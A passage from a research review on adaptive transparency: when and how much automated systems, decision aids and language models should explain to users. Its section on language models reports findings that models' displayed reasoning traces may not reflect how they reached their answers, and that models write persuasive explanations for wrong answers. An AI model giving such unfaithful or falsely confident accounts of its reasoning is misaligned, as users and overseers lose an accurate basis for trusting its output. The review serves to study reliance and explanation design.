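Most of the adaptive systems described so far respond to high workload by showing less. A system could instead keep the full explanation and deliver it when the user is less busy. This loses nothing if the information is still useful by then. A message about a new route can wait 20 seconds if the turn is a minute away, but a warning about the car in front can't.

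Research on interruptions supports the idea. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people interrupted during a task took longer, made more errors, and felt more annoyed and anxious than people interrupted between tasks.

They tested delay with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who rode as passengers in a fully automated car in virtual reality. Under one policy, a voice described every event as soon as it happened. Under a selective policy, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds, or stayed silent, depending on the event and on what the passenger was doing. Passengers watched the road, did a counting task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone. They rated each message from 1 to 7:

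| Event and activity | Selective policy | Interruption, immediate → selective | Usefulness, immediate → selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked drop-off, video | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Later arrival time, counting task | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
| Mild slowdown, video | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
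| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle, counting task | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |

Delaying messages made them less disruptive without significantly reducing their usefulness, and passengers considered both delayed messages more appropriate than immediate ones. Silence also reduced interruption, but it lowered usefulness each time. Overall trust was almost identical under the immediate policy (4.95) and the selective policy (4.96).

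For the emergency vehicle, both policies played the same recording at the same moment, but passengers found it significantly more interrupting under the selective policy. The surrounding messages, or chance, can therefore shift a rating by about half a point. Ratings for delayed messages dropped by roughly three times that much, so those drops are probably real.

The reason delay worked is less clear. The arrival-time message came during a break in the counting task, a timing supported by interruption research. But the drop-off message came in the middle of the video, with no planned break, and passengers still found it less of an interruption than the immediate one. Hamid and colleagues tried only one length of delay and did not measure performance on the phone tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment how long a system should wait or how much waiting helps passengers concentrate.

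Passengers who initially trusted automated vehicles more also viewed the selective policy more favourably. Initial trust correlated strongly with how appropriate they found the policy (r = .79), and the correlation held for delayed messages (r = .71) as well as silent ones. Some people took silence as a sign of good judgement, while others wanted proof that the car had noticed the event. A system might therefore use trust as well as workload to decide whether to hold a message. For a busy user with little trust, it could give a brief acknowledgement immediately and the reasons later.

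Passengers may also have worked harder to interpret events when they got no message, though they did not report this. When they were watching the road, their pupils widened more during events without a message than during events with one. Wider pupils can indicate mental effort, but passengers may also just have been more alert.

The researchers scripted the selective policy in advance, deciding what to do for each event, and no software estimated anyone's state. A real system would have to predict when the user's workload will fall, and have a plan for when it doesn't. If several messages build up while the user is busy, delivering them all in the first quiet moment could make that moment busy too. Users may also forget which event a late explanation refers to. All of this evidence comes from passengers, who had nothing to supervise.

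### Advice before or after a first judgement

With a decision aid, the important action is the person's own decision. Designers can show the advice along with the problem or wait until the person has made a provisional choice. Showing it before that choice risks anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) measures anchoring with a simple ratio:

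anchoring index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

If the anchor is 100, the true value is 200 and someone estimates 150, the index is 0.5. An index of 0 means the person repeated the anchor. In *Bias by Necessity*, the index averaged 0.51 when people saw the anchor before the background information and 0.68 when they saw it afterwards, so the anchor influenced estimates more when it came first. Similarly, *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews.

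Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of an AI's conclusions affects professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with each X-ray, while the other eight saw them only after making provisional diagnoses, which they could then revise.

The AI marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below 60% should look much alike, so if radiologists report far more of those just above it, the triangle is probably influencing them. The chance of reporting a finding jumped at the threshold by an estimated 24 percentage points when radiologists could see the AI's conclusions from the start, and by 11 points when they diagnosed first.

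The 13-point difference is a better estimate of anchoring than the full 24. Radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, so at least part of their 11-point jump probably comes from the X-rays themselves. The effect was mostly limited to findings that were not critical to the animal's health, perhaps because radiologists checked the critical ones more carefully.

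Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 91% with the AI's conclusions first and 90% with the radiologist's own diagnosis first. The sample was too small to detect a difference of that size. For findings on which experts usually agree, the averages show a trade-off:

| | AI's conclusions first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

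Seeing the AI's answer first raises accuracy by two points when the AI is right and lowers it by four when the AI is wrong. By these figures, seeing it first produces more correct answers overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is only an illustration, because the standard errors are as large as four points. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. A clinic that worried more about the AI's mistakes than its radiologists' might still want the radiologists to make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer.

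People who make a decision before seeing an AI's advice can anchor on their own judgment. Radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI, even though the AI's accuracy, 94%, was higher than theirs. They also rated its help as less useful. Diagnosing first did not take significantly longer, but much of the advice is wasted if people rarely reconsider.

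Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which judging before seeing the advice slightly improved predictions, one by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and one of their own that found no anchoring.

These results also affect how to read other research on reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. Many experiments use this order, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system. Comparing the first and final answers shows when the advice changed someone's mind, but an aid that shows its advice immediately could produce more over-reliance than these experiments suggest.

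A system can also wait for the user's first judgement and then decide whether advice is needed. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built an aid that gave advice only when it was likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with it than with aids that advised on a fixed basis.

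## Should the user choose the level instead?

Most of the systems described so far decide how much to show the user and when. Adaptable transparency leaves that decision to the user, who might press a button to open a fuller display. The system then needs no eye tracker or model of the user's trust.

Letting the user choose also keeps authority with the person responsible for the result. A driver who switches the boxes off knows why they are gone, whereas automatic changes can confuse people. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue for automation that people adjust themselves, as a supervisor delegates tasks to a subordinate. They claim this can improve situation awareness and performance and keep workload more balanced.

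Tatasciore and colleagues also draw on theories of attention, which hold that people are more likely to look at information, and to think about it properly, if they expect it to be useful. Someone who asks for an explanation presumably expects that, so they may read it more carefully than one that appears unasked. Letting users choose might therefore reduce how much wrong advice people accept in the vehicle task, which fuller fixed displays have not done.

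However, choosing takes effort, and people have to know when they need help. Suppose that a fuller display prevents a mistake on 30 missions out of 100, which is worth 10 points each time, and wastes 2 points of effort on the other 70. With these invented numbers, the results are:

| Who decides | Opened when useful | Opened when not useful | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (always open) | 30 | 70 | 160 |
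| User who always knows | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| User who usually knows | 27 | 7 | 256 |
| User who often misjudges | 18 | 21 | 138 |

The last user opens the display on only 39 missions but does worse than someone who always sees it. If deciding whether to open it takes off another half a point per mission, each of the three users loses 50 more points. A permanent display that wastes less effort is also harder to beat. If it wasted none, it would score 300, and no user could do better by closing it.

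### Choosing a display for each mission

Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose the transparency level in the same two experiments that compared fixed displays. Each participant completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high, and 50 on which they chose the level. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions, and participants could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

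In the first experiment, 73 students studied each mission for six seconds, without seeing the advice, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. They then picked a display, if they had a choice, and had up to 24 seconds to choose a vehicle. A label marked the mission as low or high risk, and a mistake on a high-risk mission cost more of the bonus.

Students chose high transparency on 39% of missions. These missions had an average difficulty rating of 5.5, compared with 3.9 for the missions on which they chose low transparency. They chose high transparency on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference (p = .10).

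The second experiment, with 88 new students, removed the risk labels, the difficulty ratings and the six-second preview. Each mission opened with the low-transparency display, and students could switch to high at any time within the 30-second limit. They switched on 43% of missions, bringing the average for the two experiments to 41%. Of those who switched at least once, 63% said they had based the decision on how difficult the mission seemed.

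People used the choice very differently. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose high transparency and 16 always did, so almost a third in effect chose a fixed display.

| Measure | Choice in experiment 1 | Choice in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | Better than low, similar to high | Better than low, not significantly different from high |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
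| Telling good advice from bad (d′) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Decision time | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Workload | Higher than with fixed displays (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .050) |
| Trust | No significant difference | Higher than low (p = .03), similar to high |

Letting people choose the display did not improve their use of the advice overall. In the first experiment, students accepted 91% of the correct advice when they chose the display, compared with 88% with low transparency and 92% with high. But they were also more inclined to agree than they were with low transparency, and they caught no more of the wrong advice. Fixed high transparency had the same effects, slightly more strongly.

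The first experiment also comes close to the random control that tests of adaptive transparency have lacked. Its fixed missions mixed the two displays in random order, so students got high transparency on half of them, regardless of the mission or the student. When students chose the display themselves, they did so according to difficulty, but they accepted only slightly more of the correct advice, 91% compared with an average of about 90% on the fixed missions.

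The evidence that choosing adds to workload is mixed. Students had to confirm the assigned display before every fixed mission, so the extra workload when they chose did not come from an extra click. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that it came from having to decide. But students gave only one rating for all 100 fixed missions, and in the second experiment, where they rated their workload after every mission, the difference was not quite significant.

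Being able to choose probably did little for trust either. Students trusted the Recommender more when they could choose the display than when they always had the low one, but no more than when they always had the high one. They may have trusted it more simply because they sometimes saw its calculations.

### Why choosing did not help

One likely reason is that students had little to gain by keeping the fuller display closed. A fuller display might clutter the screen or take time to load, but Tatasciore and colleagues left out both drawbacks because students in a pilot study had been reluctant to select high transparency. In most of their experiments, high transparency also made decisions faster and reduced workload, so a user who keeps such a display closed may lose some of its benefit.

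Students may also have misjudged when they needed more transparency. They could tell that a mission was difficult, but not necessarily that the Recommender was about to make a mistake. In the first experiment, they chose the display before seeing any advice, so a strange recommendation could not prompt them to ask for more. In the second experiment it could, but a student who had overlooked the same hazard as the Recommender would not find its advice strange.

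Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude that students asked for too little transparency. They could not usefully compare accuracy on the missions where students chose high transparency with accuracy on the others, because the high-transparency missions were probably harder. They propose giving users a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps based on their own past performance, to help them decide when to ask.

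The same problem makes it hard to test whether people read information more carefully when they asked for it. A yoked experiment could test this by letting one person choose each display and showing a partner the same displays. If the person who chose caught more wrong advice, asking for the information would be the likely cause.

The right level may also depend on the person. In unpublished data, Tatasciore and colleagues found that high transparency helped people more if they had better attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) studied how attentional control affects which level of automation people prefer. People may not prefer the level that helps them most, so a designer who wants to rely on their choices needs to measure both preference and benefit.

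### Asking for information in any order

Tatasciore and colleagues know of only one earlier study of this kind, and its results were more encouraging. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared people who requested information as they needed it with people who stepped through all of it in a fixed order. Tatasciore and colleagues report that those who could choose selected high transparency on 68% of trials, and that they decided faster and trusted the system more than the other group, with similar accuracy.

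The same researchers describe an experiment with 36 students in a short paper in the workshop volume *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Students planned surveillance with a range of unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended two plans, and students had to choose the better one or reject both. The agent's explanation had three parts: the facts it had perceived, what it inferred from them, and what it predicted. In one version, students opened whichever parts they wanted, and in the other, they went through them in order.

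| Measure | On request | Fixed order | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 55.0% | 50.6% | .31 |
| Response time | 55.5 | 65.0 | .04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | .01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | .25 |

(The paper labels the response times as percentages, but they are presumably seconds.)

Some of the workshop paper's claims go beyond these results. It says information on request reduced workload, but it lists no measure of workload. It also says students found the system much easier to use, although the difference in usability was small and not significant.

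Choosing was probably faster because people could read one or two parts of the explanation instead of going through all three. This is a good reason not to force people through an explanation step by step, but it doesn't show that choice is better than a display like the Recommender's graph, which presents everything at once and lets people look where they like.

The students may also have asked for information more often than people in the vehicle experiments because their task seemed harder. They were right only about half the time, whereas the students in the vehicle experiments accepted around 90% of correct advice.

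Giving users information on request does not always raise trust. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, a student thesis, found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction with explanations between a baseline and a version that offered visual explanations on demand.

### Switching automation by button or by brain signal

Research on automation offers a direct comparison of user choice with automatic switching. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) distinguish between what an adaptive system changes and what triggers the change. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, compared user choice and automatic switching as triggers for changing whether a person or a computer did a task. The same two triggers could also control a display.

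Participants did several tasks at once on a simulated cockpit screen. They kept a moving circle on a target, held two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched for failures in an automated system. They also had to remember the readings on surrounding gauges, and the researchers used their recall to measure situation awareness. The computer could take over only the task of keeping the circle on the target.

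In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and software used it to calculate how engaged the participant was:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Alpha, beta and theta are the strengths of brain waves in three frequency bands, of which beta is the fastest. The software recalculated the score every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of data. To keep engagement steady, it switched the tracking task between person and computer when the score moved away from the participant's usual level. In the second experiment, participants pressed the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for ten seconds.

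Both experiments had yoked controls, who got a partner's pattern of switches. Each experiment had 40 students, of whom the researchers analysed 36.

| What controlled the switching | Workload (0–100) | Fuel error | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own brain signals | 58.6 | 159.8 | 29.8 |
| Partner's brain signals | 63.3 | 146.3 | 28.1 |
| Own button | 73.5 | 182.8 | 33.6 |
| Partner's button | 60.5 | 127.7 | 27.2 |

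Workload was 20% lower with brain-based switching than with the button (p = .006), while performance did not differ significantly. Bailey and colleagues consider this an important advantage of adaptive systems. However, most of the gap seems to come from the button adding workload rather than from brain-based switching reducing it. People who controlled the switching with their brain signals reported slightly less workload than their yoked partners, but the difference was not significant. People with the button reported 13 points more workload than their yoked partners (p = .016) and controlled the fuel worse (p = .002).

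Bailey and colleagues attribute this drawback to the extra task the button creates. Users have to watch their own performance and decide when it is getting worse, which takes attention away from the fuel tanks. They also found that people who pressed the button more often did worse at tracking and reported a higher workload, but this could be because people who were already struggling asked for more help.

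They also conclude that brain-based switching helped people who tend to be complacent about automation stay aware of the situation, but the evidence is incomplete. In the significant follow-up comparisons they report, complacent people in the yoked group remembered fewer readings than people who were not complacent. Testing the conclusion requires comparing complacent people in the yoked group with complacent people whose own brain signals controlled the switching.

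Automatic timing did not clearly help in another experiment either. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, although the level changed more often in the first group. Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked experiment next.

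Part of this evidence may apply to displays. A person deciding whether to open an explanation also has to judge how well they are coping, which could take attention from the task. The size of the effect may differ, because Bailey and colleagues' button worked for only ten seconds at a time. Anyone who wanted continuous help had to press it six times a minute, while a driver can open a display once and leave it open for the whole journey.

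People may also have different reasons for not wanting to press each kind of button. Most participants with the space bar used automation only about 7% of the time, and Bailey and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators preferred to keep manual control. Opening an explanation doesn't require giving up control, which might be one reason Tatasciore and colleagues' students chose high transparency much more often. But an explanation gives a busy person more to read, instead of taking over a task for a while as automation does.

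### Sharing the decision

The user and the system can also share control of the display. Bailey and colleagues cite a definition by Scerbo under which this would count as adaptive, because either the user or the system can start a change.

The system could suggest a level and let the user confirm it. If the system's estimate is good, this helps people who don't notice that they need more information, and they can still refuse. The voluntary handoffs that raised the US Army aviators' trust used this arrangement for automation. But a suggestion interrupts the user, even when its purpose is to show less because they are busy. In that case, it may be better to make the change automatically and provide a button that reverses it.

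Research on adaptive automation provides some support for this. *Teaming with Technology*, which combines findings across studies, reports healthier trust when events or the user's state trigger a change and the user can see the change and quickly override it. It warns that when performance triggers the change, opaque or badly timed switching can erode trust and narrow people's attention. These findings concern changes in automation, so they support an override button for displays only indirectly.

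The user could also set limits in advance and let the system adapt within them. A driver could insist on always seeing pedestrians marked and forbid spoken explanations during phone calls. This moves the effort of choosing to a time when the user is less busy. These limits would also be easy to add to the armour controller, which could exclude any level the user had ruled out.

Users could also set the controller's priorities. Akash and colleagues themselves chose ζ, the armour controller's balance between accuracy and speed, but a search team could choose it before each mission and leave the moment-to-moment decisions to the controller. The team is a better judge of what matters than the software is, and it would not have to monitor its own workload.

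Miller and Parasuraman's delegation works in a similar way. The person and the automation share a model of the task, divided into smaller and smaller parts, and the person can delegate a large part or a small one. Miller and Parasuraman compare this to a sports team's playbook, which lets a coach call a complex plan by name because everyone already knows the steps. They built a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned aircraft. *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*, by de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, describes a system for unmanned aircraft that combines delegation with an adaptive interface.

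Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that what people delegate should also shape what the system tells them, since automation cannot save them mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. If an operator asks for a route that avoids main roads, for instance, the system should report that it has to cross one, but it need not explain every turn. By giving the instruction, the operator has chosen what to hear about without making a separate decision about transparency.

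The system can also tell the user that an explanation is available and let them choose whether to open it. In the workshop volume, Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe software that helps one operator supervise more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. A new intelligence report may affect several vehicles' tasks in ways that are hard to follow. The software traces these effects, notifies the operator when an explanation is ready, and can adjust the explanation's detail to the operator's workload and what they have already seen. The researchers describe how the software builds explanations but do not test them on operators.

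This arrangement suits people who check work after it is finished. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a paper on multi-step AI agents, cites research in which developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and more often reviewed their work afterwards. It recommends an overview of the whole process, with individual steps available when the user needs them. Reviewers have time to open those steps because no car or search team depends on their immediate response.

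When the system is wrong, the user may see no reason to ask for details, so the overview needs to show what might be worth checking. In the apartment experiments, the short red message about an unusual combination of rooms could have done this, with the full formula one click away. The user would still choose how much detail to see after the system decided to show the message.

A controller could also learn from these decisions. Someone who opens an explanation probably has some time to read it, and someone who keeps closing explanations may be busy. These choices are more direct evidence than a wandering gaze, but they are still ambiguous, because a user may open an explanation out of distrust or curiosity, or ignore one because they already know the answer.

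## How much should a language model show of its reasoning and uncertainty?

Most of the displays described so far had a limited amount to show. The armour robot's danger bar showed a sensor reading, and the Recommender's graph showed the steps of a calculation. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates its explanation as prose, the same way it generates its answer. The explanation can be one line or several pages long, and it can be just as well written when the answer is wrong.

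In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each answer, and only three of the 12 paragraphs supporting wrong answers were self-contradictory.

Prose can also be harder to check than a graphic. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a chatbot's answers were easy to get but hard to inspect. Participants generally found the chatbot more useful than a dashboard, but their preference shifted towards the dashboard when they were asked which they would use based on their confidence in it.

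### Does a longer explanation help?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. In its two main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its answer, but did not show participants this number.

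The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

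In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference.

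The scores were low at every length partly because the researchers varied the confidence stated in the explanations independently of the model's actual confidence. Each explanation said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and participants who took this wording seriously were often misled.

The first experiment probably also exaggerates how much people overestimate language models in everyday use. By design, it included many questions on which the models were unsure, and they got only about half of the exam questions right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would naturally guess too high.

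Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound too sure. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. A model that has already given an answer may also continue with whatever text best fits that answer. The experiments did not test either reason.

Explanations can still help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, and were 29% more accurate and 25% more confident with them. However, these figures combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

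### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues measured these cases separately. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of an imaginary model called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Minutes when right | Minutes when wrong |
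|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when they saw nothing else because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but took people some extra time. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% said they were likely to ask one if it gave no explanation or sources, compared with 28% if it gave an explanation.

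Whether to show an explanation along with the sources depends on how often the model is right. By these figures, adding an explanation produces more correct answers if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, sources alone are better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one. These calculations assume that people would respond the same way to a more accurate model, which the experiment did not test.

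Contradictions in an explanation helped people notice that the answer was wrong. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. But the contradictions all came from the same three questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

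Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. People chose whether to click, so this gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. This matters because, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a model's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones left over from other people's questions. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. A source therefore helps if someone reads it, but it can also merely make an answer look researched.

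Showing evidence in more detail doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched individual claims in a model's answer to evidence from research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface (p = .015), but did not rely on it significantly less (p = .313). Several made few edits to the model's text because they were short of time.

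### Where to put the sources

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, studied whether the position of sources affects how people use them. They had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot that cited web pages. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four sources. They saw one of four layouts:

- a list of sources hidden behind a button;
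- a card that appeared when the cursor rested on a citation;
- a list at the end of each answer;
- a sidebar with each source next to its citation.

The layout had no significant effect on trust, perceived transparency or confidence. People spent little time reading the sources they opened. The average ranged from 23 seconds with the cards to 69 seconds with the hidden list, in sessions that typically lasted about 23 minutes. As the number of citations increased, workload rose more with the cards than with the hidden list.

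A language model scored the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined evidence from several sources. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the hidden list when the conversation contained few citations, but higher when it contained many. Based on the published coefficients, the crossover was at roughly 18 citations, and the average conversation contained about 26.

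He and Liu conclude that the sidebar can reverse the harm done by information overload. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the number of citations depended on each person's conversation with the chatbot. People who asked for more evidence may have been more careful writers, though this alone would not explain why more citations were associated with better scores mainly for those with the sidebar. The result is a good reason to test layouts with different amounts of information, but the study did not measure whether any layout helps people reject wrong answers.

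### Showing the model's working

Many recent models generate a long passage of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A chatbot can display this text in full, summarise it or hide it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these options on problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and half of them were.

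| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. Calculated from the unrounded figures, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.57 with the trace, 0.54 with arguments on both sides and 0.16 with the answer alone. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

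However, neither display is clearly better. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the seven-point drop in how often people accepted wrong answers when shown two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. Two-sided arguments are still promising, because they resemble the counter-explanations that helped Srinivasan and Thomason's participants when their trust was high.

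For a trace to help people find mistakes, they must also be able to see what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning about moral situations. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind it, then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

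People reported an error in 69% of the cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% of those where it included invented details, and only 39% of those where it left out an important step. They also reported an error in 16% of the cases with no planted error. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model almost as much as those who saw sound reasoning.

Missing steps were also the most common error the researchers found in six models' ordinary reasoning. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since the missing step may be obvious. But the finding is a reason to be careful with summaries, which have to leave out part of the trace. A reader may not notice if the missing part is where the model went wrong.

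Displayed reasoning can affect people's impressions as well as their decisions. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that, before replying, showed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that emphasised expertise, or no thoughts. Their ratings of its empathy and trustworthiness differed across the three versions. The thoughts served as self-presentation, which has little to do with the quality of the chatbot's advice.

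There is less evidence about how much work it takes to check displayed reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people examine an AI's plan before it carried out a writing task. Workload did not differ significantly between the types of prompt (p = .39). The group without prompts did not rate their workload, so the study did not measure how much work the checking added.

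### Is it the reasoning that produced the answer?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A thermal image from the armour robot recorded what its camera detected, but a language model's written explanation may describe a good method that has little to do with the one the model used.

According to Palod and colleagues, several studies show only a loose link between whether a model's reasoning trace is correct and whether its answer is. They cite *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others, as evidence that models do not always follow the reasoning they display. They also cite 2025 work by Karthik Valmeekam and others as evidence that a trace need not make sense for the answer to be right.

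Users can also trust the wrong kind of explanation. When participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, one-sided arguments did best, with 83% of ratings positive, compared with 57% for full traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers.

Kim and colleagues found a similar belief when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine believed its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers, often because the explanations listed steps or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

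An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, can still be useful. A reader who can check every line of a mathematical proof doesn't need to know how the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the argument and uses it to judge how careful the model was. In that case, a longer trace provides little evidence of reliability unless it is faithful.

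Palod and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of full reasoning traces. A user who sees only the summary cannot tell whether it leaves out or changes part of the trace, or whether the trace was faithful in the first place.

### Putting uncertainty into words

A model can also say how sure it is, which takes much less reading than an explanation. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident when the model said it was sure. Since people's confidence followed the wording, such wording is useful if it matches the model's actual confidence.

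The researchers tested this by simulation. They chose two thresholds for the model's probability and assigned "not sure" to answers below the lower one, "sure" to answers above the higher one, and "somewhat sure" to those in between. They then kept only the responses in which the participant had seen the assigned wording. Compared with the estimates of people who had seen ordinary explanations, the estimates in these responses were closer to the model's actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

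Nobody used a model that consistently followed this rule. People might have done better once they learned that its wording was informative, or they might have become too wary of every "not sure". The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, and the model writes its explanation after the rule has chosen the wording.

That last step can introduce new mistakes. In one example, a model correctly said that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. Instructed to sound unsure, it added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. The model gave a false reason for doubt, which a plain statement of its confidence would have avoided.

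Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people answer the exam questions. They knew little about the subjects, and when they replaced the model's answer, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful if the person can look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision, so a warning could work well alongside a good source.

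The wording of the reasoning seems to matter less for agreement. Park and colleagues compared hedged language ("might", "perhaps") with neutral and confident language ("clearly", "without doubt"). People reported errors in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. They already had opinions about the moral situations, while the people judging exam answers had little other information to rely on.

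The researchers interpret the drop in reported errors as a sign of less scrutiny. However, the three percentages appear to include reasoning with no planted error, since they are too low to be averages for flawed reasoning alone. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident language also makes people miss real errors.

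### Which assistants adapt to the user?

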